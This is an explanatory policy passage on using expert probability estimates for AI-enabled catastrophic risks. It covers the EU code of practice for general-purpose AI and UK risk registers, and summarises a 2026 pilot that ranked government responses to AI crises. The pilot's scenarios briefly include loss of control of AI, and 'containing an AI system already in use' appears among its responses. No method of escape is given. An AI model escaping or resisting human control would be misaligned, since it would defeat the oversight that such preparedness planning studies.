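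The case against relying on expert estimates is strongest when one headline probability is used to justify a costly restriction. It is weaker when a range of estimates is used to choose between two tests, because a mistake wastes some money and the result provides evidence everybody can examine. It also applies less to the laboratory steps in causing an epidemic, which researchers can measure, than to how many people would try to cause one.

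### What official guidance asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows companies to use expert judgment to estimate risks but doesn't specify how to test experts' calibration or combine their answers. Companies that sign the code are expected to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks, including help with biological weapons, from their most advanced models. They can draw on expert panels and forecasts, and can express the estimate as a rating, a risk matrix or a probability distribution.

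National risk registers usually rank threats by likelihood and impact. The UK's register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. This resembles the rule of guarding against the worst credible estimate, except that officials also judge how likely the scenario is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the assessment behind the register for leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The experts' median of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic is 300 times that minimum. The two-year limit is the bigger obstacle, because a survey in early 2025 about the risk in 2028 falls outside it.

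Ranking a threat correctly does not guarantee useful preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not account for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 does.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments instead ask what they would need to be able to do in a range of AI crises, without estimating how likely each one is. In a pilot, they rated possible government responses against scenarios involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and concentration of power, then ranked the responses under five decision rules, such as avoiding harmful side effects or preparing only for the worst scenarios. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. But under a rule that counted only responses able to stop a crisis outright,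 containing an AI system already in use came first and mobilising institutions fell almost to the bottom.

If that pattern held up, a government could begin some preparations before deciding whose probabilities to believe. But the pilot is too small to establish the pattern. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 responses themselves, with at most two ratings for each. A larger panel might therefore disagree about the ratings as much as other experts disagree about probabilities.
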